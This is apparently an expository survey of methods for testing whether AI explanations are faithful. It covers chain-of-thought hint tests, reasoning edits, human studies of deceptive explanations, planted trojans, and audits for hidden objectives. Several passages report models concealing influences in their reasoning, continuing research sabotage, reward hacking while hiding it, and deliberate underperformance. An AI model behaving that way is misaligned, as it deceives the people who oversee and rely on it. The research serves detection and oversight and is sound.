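For small neural networks, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. A variant that explains the model at the nearest point it finds with the opposite decision took 4.85 minutes to prove and 0.30 seconds to check. These networks had only two layers of 16 units, and LIME used 300 altered copies, so the times are weak evidence of how long large models would take.

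ExpProof would stop a bank from secretly explaining a surrogate or using different models for different applicants. It would not stop the manipulation that Heo and colleagues studied, because a bank could alter the model before committing to it. Yadav and colleagues note that preventing this would require a proof of how the bank trained the model. A valid proof also does not make LIME faithful or stable. With a different random number, LIME might give the same applicant a different list of reasons, and the proof for that list would be valid too.

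The bank can also choose convenient settings before committing to them. If the commitment covered the record of choices that Shanklin and colleagues recommend, applicants could verify that the bank had kept its commitment, and a regulator could judge whether the settings were reasonable.

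## Checking the reasons a language model gives for its answers

A bank that uses a language model to make decisions doesn't need a separate program like LIME to explain them, because the model can write out its own reasons. Written reasons are easier to read than a list of scores but harder to test. A deletion test needs a ranking of the input features, which written reasons don't provide. They may also depend on facts or arithmetic that aren't in the input, and their worst fault may be an omission.

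The timing of an explanation also matters, because one written after the answer can't have affected it. A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before answering and uses to produce the answer, so it is part of the computation as well as an explanation. Researchers can test it by changing the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions the change, or by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

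### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the planted-hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put misleading cues in the prompt, such as an answer from a supposed expert, as Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

In the usual version, the evaluator asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. Only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option count. The score is

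$$\text{rate}=\frac{\text{switches to the hinted option where the reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}} .$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 200 questions and to one of the other two options on 80. The reasoning mentions the hint in 60 of the 200 cases, so the rate is 30%. But the 80 switches to options that nobody suggested show that the model sometimes changes its answer by chance. If chance switches fall evenly on the three available options, about 40 of the 200 would have happened anyway. The hint then caused only 160 switches, and the corrected rate is 60 ÷ 160 = 37.5%. In general, if the model switches to the hinted option on a share $p$ of the questions and to any other option on a share $q$, and there are $n$ options, then

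$$\text{corrected rate}=\frac{\text{rate}}{1-\dfrac{q}{(n-2)\,p}} .$$

This assumes that the reasoning never mentions the hint after a chance switch. Asking the question a second time without the hint would measure chance switches more directly.

### Three rates for one model

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions from MMLU and graduate-level science questions from GPQA. By Young's account, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness. When reinforcement learning led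 a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Other researchers got different results for DeepSeek-R1. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that it described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that the gap from Anthropic's 39% comes from more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate also depends on the type of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how the hints were worded and what instructions were given to whoever judged the reasoning.

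### Newer models

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, most of them from late 2025 or early 2026, on 498 MMLU and GPQA questions. The six hints were a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, an answer key in the question's metadata, an automatic grader's key, an answer obtained through unauthorised access to a database, and a reordering that always put the target first. Reordering rarely changed an answer, and the main results exclude it. The other five hints changed 10,276 answers.

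Young judged the reasoning in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a keyword search looked for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement, and reasoning without a match went to a panel of three language models. A separate keyword search checked the final answers, which users normally read. The table shows the results for eight of the models.

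| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint (Claude Sonnet 4) | Reasoning acknowledges the hint (phrases and panel) | Final answer contains a keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 9.2% |
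| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 29.8% |

The final column matters most to someone who sees only the answer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged the hint most often in its reasoning, but a loan applicant who read only its final answers would almost never learn about the hint.

Across all 12 models, Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% of the reasoning as acknowledging the hint, and the other method classified 82.6% that way. They differed most on the professor's opinion, at 53.9% and 97.3%, presumably because the reasoning often named the professor without giving the opinion as a reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of 12 by one method and first by the other, although Young states that the ranking of models is stable across the two. By Claude Sonnet 4's classification, models acknowledged a supposed earlier answer of their own least often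 (35.5%) and the unauthorised access most often (79.4%). Young doesn't correct for chance switches, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

Studies from later in 2026 confirm that measured faithfulness depends heavily on the details of the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with where and how a cue reaches the model. The judge in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) accepts a remark that an option "seems to be the expected answer" even if the model doesn't explain who expected it, though a stricter judge would not.

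A model that attributed every answer to the hint would get a perfect score on the planted-hint test. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) avoids this problem by also testing cases where the hint made no difference and attributing the answer to it is therefore wrong. Untrained models almost never attributed their answers to the hint. A version of Claude Opus that explained another model's answers did so every time a user had suggested an answer, even when the suggestion had made no difference. Evaluators should therefore report how often explanations wrongly attribute an answer to the hint, as well as how often they correctly acknowledge its influence.

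Some failures don't involve hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. If a model argues that river A is longer than river B, and then argues that B is longer than A when the question is reversed, at least one of the arguments is probably a rationalisation. Reasoning can also fail to match what the model does next, which a planted-hint test would not detect. Forum notes called *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* summarise a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to continue work that already contained small acts of research sabotage. It continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6, and in those cases its output was much more likely to be unfaithful to its reasoning.

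### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation may omit a hint because it is incomplete, as any short account of a huge computation must be. They tested three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the planted-hint test marked at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. They then sampled the reasoning 128 times per question. If $n$ samples switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among $k$ samples is

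$$\text{faithful@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over the questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 0.9 at $k=16$. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

The applicant at the bank, though, gets only one explanation. If each sample had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, faithful@16 would be $1-0.87^{16}$, or about 0.89, but 87% of applicants would still get an explanation that left it out. The judge's errors also accumulate across samples. If the judge wrongly reported a mention in 5% of samples, in the same independent way, a model that never mentioned the hint would have a faithful@16 of 0.56. This is a concern because only 36% of the mentions that Zaman and Srivastava's judge reported were genuine, and it found only 31% of the genuine ones.

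Their other experiment is more convincing. It asks whether the hint affects the answer directly or through the reasoning. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning the model writes for each, and let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer. The two effects are the averages of

$$\text{direct}=p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect}=p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c).$$

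Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint or the reasoning the hint produced, 0.40 with only the hint, and 0.35 with only that reasoning. The direct effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and the indirect effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found a statistically significant indirect effect in all three models, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

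The reasoning therefore helped to move the model towards the hinted answer. This is little reassurance to a reader, who sees arguments for that answer and never learns what prompted them. Zaman and Srivastava say the planted-hint test is best seen as a test of whether a model reports a known influence. That is a narrower question than faithfulness, but it is the one someone needs answered when a third party may have planted the influence.

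Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues measure completeness separately in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They use a language model to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored well, but Emmons and colleagues warn that their method does not replace tests against deliberately evasive models.

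### Editing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) keep the question the same and edit the model's reasoning. They use four kinds of edit, each to test for one way the reasoning could be unfaithful.

| Edit | What the evaluator does | What counts against the reasoning | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer | The answer stays the same | A model that relies on its reasoning needs the missing part |
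| Adding mistakes | Puts a mistake in one sentence and lets the model continue | The answer stays the same | The model doesn't notice and correct the mistake |
| Filler | Replaces the reasoning with dots | The dots raise accuracy | Dots give the model the same extra computing time but no content |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the beginning and lets the model continue | Accuracy falls | Rewording keeps the meaning but destroys any code hidden in the wording |

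One test question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. When the evaluator changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer depended on the written calculation.

Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Giving the model dots in place of reasoning did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the reasoning hardly affected it, so the model was probably not benefiting from extra computing time or from information encoded in the wording. These results are weak evidence about current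 models because the reasoning averaged only four sentences, while the median length for the models in Young's study ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. Researchers still use the four edits, for instance in *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which compares reasoning in languages with different amounts of training data.

### Why the answer may stay the same

If a model gives the same answer without its written reasoning, it didn't need that reasoning to reach the answer, but the reasoning may still be faithful. For example, a model might reject an applicant with enormous debts whether or not it writes out its reasoning first, and the debts would still be the real reason. Lanham and colleagues accept this point and argue only that reasoning has more ways to be unfaithful if the answer does not depend on it.

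They nevertheless used the share of unchanged answers to compare models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets of questions, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* that a weak model may keep its answer simply because it prefers a certain letter. They correct for this by dividing the share of unchanged answers by the share of questions on which the model, without reasoning, picks the same letter after the options are reshuffled. A model that always picks A keeps its answer 100% of the time in both tests, so its score is 1. An accurate model might keep its answer 90% of the time when it reasons,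 but pick the same letter only about 25% of the time after four options are reshuffled, because the right answer has usually moved. Its score is 0.90 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6, which counts as far less faithful.

The other reason is that capable models are often right both with and without reasoning. If a model is correct on 95% of questions in each case, at least 90% of its answers must stay the same. In three families of models, Bentham and colleagues found that accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected score but only 2.5% in the uncorrected one. The correction itself probably creates part of this link, since an accurate model must choose a different letter when the right answer moves to a different letter. But they are surely right to doubt a measure that treats a correct answer as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

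A changed answer is not conclusive either, because half an argument or a row of dots is an out-of-distribution input for many models.

Tutek and colleagues train the model to forget one reasoning step, rather than editing the text, and check whether its answer changes when it writes no reasoning. Their test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. The early-answering test counts those same cases as evidence of unfaithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava ran the forgetting test on explanations that had already failed the planted-hint test. For one of the small models, at least half of the explanations that they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. An explanation can therefore fail the early-answering and planted-hint tests but pass the forgetting test.

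### Testing the measures on edited models

To find out which measure is right, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, change the information stored in a model so that they know which explanations are faithful. They make two copies of the model that give the same answer for different reasons. One copy is changed to represent Rihanna as a researcher and the other to represent her as a lawyer, so both answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

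They made such pairs for four tasks. The first used simple facts like this one. In the second, the model counted objects of a certain type, and the edits moved objects between types but left the total the same. For example, two of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits, and the answer is still two if the edited model classifies a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture. The third used analogies between countries and cities, and one copy of the model had incorrect information about capitals. The fourth had 200 questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

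In the main experiment, Zaman and Srivastava changed the models' beliefs by putting the new facts in the prompt, and they supplied the explanations instead of letting the models write them. Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which a measure $\mathcal F$ gives the faithful explanation the higher score. If $\bar\varepsilon_i$ is the explanation that is faithful to the edited model, $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ is the unfaithful one, and $Z$ is the set of pairs, then

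$$D(\mathcal F)=\frac1{|Z|}\sum_{(\bar\varepsilon_i,\tilde\varepsilon_i)\in Z}\mathbb 1\bigl(\mathcal F(\bar\varepsilon_i)>\mathcal F(\tilde\varepsilon_i)\bigr).$$

They tested seven measures, including the four edits by Lanham and colleagues, which they scored by how much the model's confidence changed instead of with a yes-or-no verdict. CC-SHAP checks whether the input words that mattered for the answer also mattered for the explanation, and it works for explanations written before or after the answer. Simulatability checks whether an explanation helps a second model predict the answer. The counterfactual-edit measure inserts a random word into the question, and an explanation fails if the word changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it. Each cell below gives the result for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B. Random guessing would average 0.5.

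| Measure | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explanation after the answer* | | | | |
| CC-SHAP | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| *Reasoning before the answer* | | | | |
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
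| Filler | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Paraphrasing was the most dependable measure, although it beat chance by a statistically significant margin in only five of its eight results. Filler had the best score for Qwen on simple facts but was much worse than chance for Gemma. No measure significantly beat chance on multi-step questions, which most resemble the reasoning people want to check. In another experiment with larger versions of Qwen, paraphrasing with the 72-billion-parameter model scored 0.94 on counting but only 0.40 on analogies.

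The zeros make the measures look worse than they are, because the formula counts a tie as a failure, and simulatability and counterfactual edits usually produce the same result for both explanations. A measure that tied on 98 pairs out of 100 and got one of the other two right would score 0.01. If each tie counted as half a success, it would score 0.50, the same as a coin toss. Such measures can't separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, but they aren't biased toward the unfaithful ones. Counting ties as failures also exaggerates the advantage that Zaman and Srivastava report for graded scores over yes-or-no results, because graded scores seldom tie.

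The method depends on the edits working, so Zaman and Srivastava checked them by measuring how probable each explanation was under the edited model. The faithful explanation should be more probable. It was nearly every time for simple facts, but less than half the time for analogies. CC-SHAP's high scores for analogies (0.90 and 0.94) and its low scores with Qwen are therefore both weak evidence of how well it works.

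They also repeated the test on Qwen with a method called MEMIT, which changes the model's parameters instead of the prompt. For simple facts, they report a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of results and conclude that the choice of editing method matters little. But the correlation is high mainly because simulatability and counterfactual edits score near zero both times. Without those two measures, the correlation is about −0.4. With MEMIT, filler fell from 0.82 to 0.46 and paraphrasing from 0.56 to 0.48, so neither beat chance. An evaluator using one of these measures should run the test on the model being evaluated, with more than one editing method.

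### When an altered text changes the answer

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, test explanations that give each word in a text a score. They attack the model with a slightly altered text that changes its answer, and argue that the model's reasons must then have changed, so a faithful explanation should change too. If $\tau$ is the rank correlation between the word scores before and after the attack, adversarial sensitivity is the average of

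$$d=1-\frac{\tau+1}{2}.$$

It is 0 if the ranking stays the same, 1 if it reverses and about 0.5 if the two rankings are unrelated.

The attacks replaced words with similar ones, changed individual characters, or swapped names, places and numbers. They targeted two small text classifiers, BERT and DistilBERT, which sorted film reviews, news stories and tweets. LIME and SHAP scored between 0.52 and 0.86, Integrated Gradients between 0.50 and 0.58, and plain Gradients between 0.04 and 0.34. Manna and Sett conclude that neither Integrated Gradients nor plain Gradients is sensitive enough. Multiplying the gradients by the input was one of the best methods on this test, although it often did poorly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

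A control that assigned random scores to words would have helped here. Without using the model, it would average about 0.5, well above plain Gradients and close to Integrated Gradients. LIME's randomness could also push its score towards 0.5, though not above it.

The main objection is that the test measures how much an explanation changes, which is robustness, and assumes that a faithful explanation would change a lot. Manna and Sett distinguish their test from robustness tests, which compare inputs that get the same answer. They also call it a necessary test, which can reject an explanation method but can't prove one faithful. But even a faithful explanation can fail it, because an answer may change when the reasons barely do. For example, suppose a made-up classifier calls a review positive if its word scores add up to more than zero. "Charming" counts 0.50, "long" −0.15 and "slow" −0.30,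 so the review is positive with a total of 0.05. Replacing "charming" with "pleasant", which counts 0.40, lowers the total to −0.05 and makes the review negative. The words still rank in the same order, so an explanation that correctly reports these scores has a sensitivity of 0.

Now suppose the explanation reports how much each word supports the predicted class. After the change, the predicted class is "negative", so every sign flips. The order changes from "charming", "long", "slow" to "slow", "long", "pleasant". This complete reversal gives a sensitivity of 1, although both explanations describe the same classifier correctly. This may partly explain the high scores of LIME and SHAP. It would also fit their lower scores on the news stories, which had more than two classes, so support for one class was no longer simply the opposite of support for another.

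## Tests with people: misleading explanations and planted faults

A written explanation can pass a faithfulness test without helping readers understand anything, or persuade them despite failing the test, so researchers have to run experiments with people to measure its effects. Some experiments measure whether a misleading explanation makes people accept a wrong answer or a bad model. In others, researchers plant a fault in a model and count how often investigators find it with a given tool.

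### Four measures of usability

Satisfaction ratings are the easiest to collect. The evaluator asks people how clear or helpful an explanation was, or how much they trust the system. The answers mostly reflect plausibility. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which aids that made people stop and think reduced their reliance on wrong advice but got worse ratings. In other research it cites, changing the task altered how much people relied on advice but not how much trust they reported.

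Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output from its explanations, needs a comparison group without explanations. If a bank's model refuses 90% of applications, someone who always guesses "refused" will be right 90% of the time, even if they understand nothing about the model.

Task accuracy is the share of decisions that people get right with the AI's help. It depends on two kinds of mistake. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Let $O$ be the share of the AI's wrong answers that people follow and $U$ the share of its right answers that they reject. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of yes-or-no cases, then

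$$\text{accuracy}=a\,(1-U)+(1-a)(1-O),$$

because anyone who rejects a wrong yes-or-no answer gives the right one.

Suppose people decide 100 such cases and the AI is right in 80. Without explanations, they follow 64 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones. With persuasive explanations, they follow 76 right answers and 17 wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
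|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 79% |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 85% |
| Accuracy if the AI is always wrong | 50% | 15% |

The explanations mainly made people more likely to agree with the AI, since someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would score 80%. They raise accuracy only when the AI is right in more than 70% of cases. If an attacker makes the AI always wrong, the explanations cut accuracy from 50% to 15%. An evaluator who reported only the first row would still recommend them. Average accuracy hides the adversarial risk, so a report should give both error rates.

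The last row assumes that people keep agreeing at the same rate when every answer is wrong. This assumption needs to be tested by experiment.

Counting how often people follow the AI's answers has a weakness too, since they might have given the same answers unaided. Many experiments therefore record a first answer, show the AI's advice, and count how often people change their minds. This method misses an attack that Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, call human error confirmation. For example, a doctor misreads a scan that the model would have read correctly, and an attacker alters the scan so that the model agrees with the doctor. The doctor's answer stays the same, so the count misses the harm to the patient, who has lost a correct second opinion.

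### A biased bail model that law students would deploy

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether explanations could make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. The model predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. Law students surveyed beforehand said such a model should use past jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender. The researchers built a model that did the opposite. They made it a list of if-then rules so that some of the students could read the model itself.

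They then wrote three other lists of rules as explanations, each agreeing with the model on at least 97% of defendants. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
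| Rules with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so 9.1% is presumably one person. Chance is still a poor explanation for a jump from about 10% to 88%, but it could easily explain the gap between 70% and 88%. The experiment therefore shows that hiding race and gender worked, but not that adding the features students wanted helped further. The students' written reasons also centred on whether race and gender appeared. Students were misled despite a warning that the explanations showed only correlations.

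The misleading rules could match the model so closely because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race, as debts were with postcode in the loan example. The study adds evidence that people with relevant training say they would act on the false reasons, though they did not decide any bail cases in the study.

Six more students could question the explanation program, for example about how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one would have deployed the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result makes sense because a person who chooses the questions is harder to mislead by omission. This protection depends on the program answering truthfully, and a dishonest owner has no reason to supply a program that does.

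### False reasons from language models

A language model can easily produce a misleading explanation for any claim. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an explanation adds to the effect of a false label. The 589 American participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. About half the feedback was deceptive.

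A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, increasing the label's effect by a little under half. Without the label-only group, the whole effect would have seemed to come from the explanations.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison was not in their registered plan, and the difference may partly reflect people's initial ratings. Someone who first rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after honest feedback but down by three after deceptive feedback.

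People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it when it came with a deceptive explanation. However, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the stated reason did not support the conclusion.

The preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes a second half of the experiment, in which another 610 people rated trivia, 311 with explanations and 299 without. One of the printed examples counts the statement that a plane's black box is black as true. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the supposedly deceptive explanation, which gives the correct colour, is the honest one. Such errors matter because a study of deception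 depends on its answer key as much as a faithfulness test depends on its ground truth. The 2025 paper bases its results on the headlines alone.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tried many styles of explanation. They asked 205 people to judge 40 exam questions each, with an answer and an explanation by Llama 3.3. The answer was right in 10 cases and wrong in 30. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on. The main measure, the trust miscalibration gap, is

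$$\Delta T=\text{average trust in wrong answers}-\text{average trust in right answers}.$$

A gap near zero means that people trust wrong and right answers equally. In the 65% of ratings that people based on the explanation, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That result is less bad than it sounds, because the comparison leaves out ratings from people who said they relied on their own knowledge, as people who spot a mistake probably will. In those excluded ratings, trust fell from 5.76 for right answers to 4.47 for wrong ones. The study also had no group that saw wrong answers without explanations. People might have given those answers 4.5 as well, in which case the explanations added nothing. Unlike Danry and colleagues, Fan and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the answer.

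Their breakdown by question shows that people trusted right answers more than wrong ones on easy questions (4.98 against 3.69), so they often noticed the errors. On hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The same happened in biology and medicine (5.10 for wrong answers, 4.76 for right ones), while in mathematics and logic they trusted wrong answers much less (3.95 against 4.98). People tended to place the most trust in explanations that cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone, and less in those that used flattery or sympathy.

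Fan and colleagues describe less educated participants as more vulnerable, but the difference is small. Participants with doctorates rated wrong answers 4.31 on average, while those with little formal education gave average ratings between 4.37 and 4.53. The ranking of individual styles is also unreliable. With 126 possible combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and format, some would look extreme by chance, and the list of the ten least persuasive includes one combination twice with different scores.

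### Arguing with people who are right

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded participants' answers rather than trust ratings, which do not show whether anyone would act on an AI's advice. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer, and answered those five again.

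The third of their four experiments, with 420 students, comes closest to an attack. On the first four questions, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Half the students learned the correct answer after each question. Some students saw only a one-line hint that named the assistant's answer without giving reasons, which makes it a good control. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

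| Earlier advice | Correct answers shown? | Conversation | Bare hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| Always right | No | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

Overall, conversation persuaded 42% of students and the hint persuaded 17%. Students who saw the correct answers learned to distrust an assistant that kept misleading them. Those who did not see the answers did not learn this, and the difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant. The worked example's assumption that people keep agreeing with an AI that is always wrong therefore seems fair when nobody tells them the outcome, as is usually the case for a refused loan applicant.

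An attacker who controls a system could also use a record of good advice to mislead people, by giving accurate answers until the case that matters. The highest figure in the table, 67%, is for students who had seen the assistant be right four times in a row.

The earlier questions show that arguments can also help. When the assistant disagreed with students who never saw the correct answers, conversation persuaded 81% when the assistant was right and 48% when it was wrong. The hint persuaded 25% and 32%, respectively. Conversation helped students tell good advice from bad, but it also made them more likely to accept bad advice. If half of the advice on these disputed questions were right, accuracy would be about 47% with the hint and 67% with the conversation. If all of it were wrong, accuracy would be 68% with the hint and 52% with the conversation. These are rough estimates, because the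 right and the wrong advice went to different students. But they match the worked example, in which the same explanations help on average and do harm under attack.

An assistant in a conversation can answer objections and repeat itself, so the study does not show how much of the effect a single written explanation would have produced.

Students in the first experiment could tell that the assistant was often wrong, but not why. After an assistant misled them repeatedly, they gave similar ratings to "made errors" (5.7 out of 7) and "was told to argue for an incorrect answer" (5.9). People who can't tell a mistake from an attack may not know whether to check one answer or stop using the system. The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisors. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time, although 94% of those who had talked to the AI recognized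 that it was an AI.

### Planted faults in an image classifier

Lakkaraju and Bastani built a fault into their bail model, so they knew what was wrong with it. Planted faults can also be used to test explanation tools. Some investigators try to find the fault with the tool and others try without it, and the difference between their success rates measures the tool's value.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A trojan makes a network respond to a particular trigger with a particular wrong output. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin spread over the whole picture. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which might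 make the network answer "cicada". The researchers chose triggers that people could recognise because they wanted to test tools meant for people.

The first test covered 16 feature attribution methods and was made easy by using images that already contained a patch. A good heatmap should highlight the patch. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector.

Real investigators seldom have an image that contains the trigger, so the main test used tools that create images from scratch to provoke a chosen output. Seven of the tools already existed and two were new. A thousand people took part. For each trojan, 900 of them saw ten images from one tool, with 100 people assigned to each tool, and the other 100 saw the images from all nine. Participants then tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

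No single tool helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average. Some barely beat guessing, and none helped much when the trigger was a visual style. People did best when they saw the images from all nine tools together, but the margin was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues conclude that investigators need several tools, because different tools fail on different trojans in ways that are hard to predict.

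The benchmark compares each tool with random guessing, which is a weaker control than a group of people answering the same questions without images. Such people might still favour some options, for instance because one trigger stands out from the other seven. Choosing from eight options is also much easier than real debugging, where nobody has a list that is sure to contain the answer.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

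In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective trained into a language model. The model had learned to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This is encouraging, but with only four teams, each team's result changes the success rate by 25 points. The game is also hard to repeat, since people who know the answer cannot play again. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that underperformed on purpose.

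Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of the human teams, and 56 models instead of one. They trained each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems, into four copies of Llama 3.3 in different ways. They also trained the copies not to confess.

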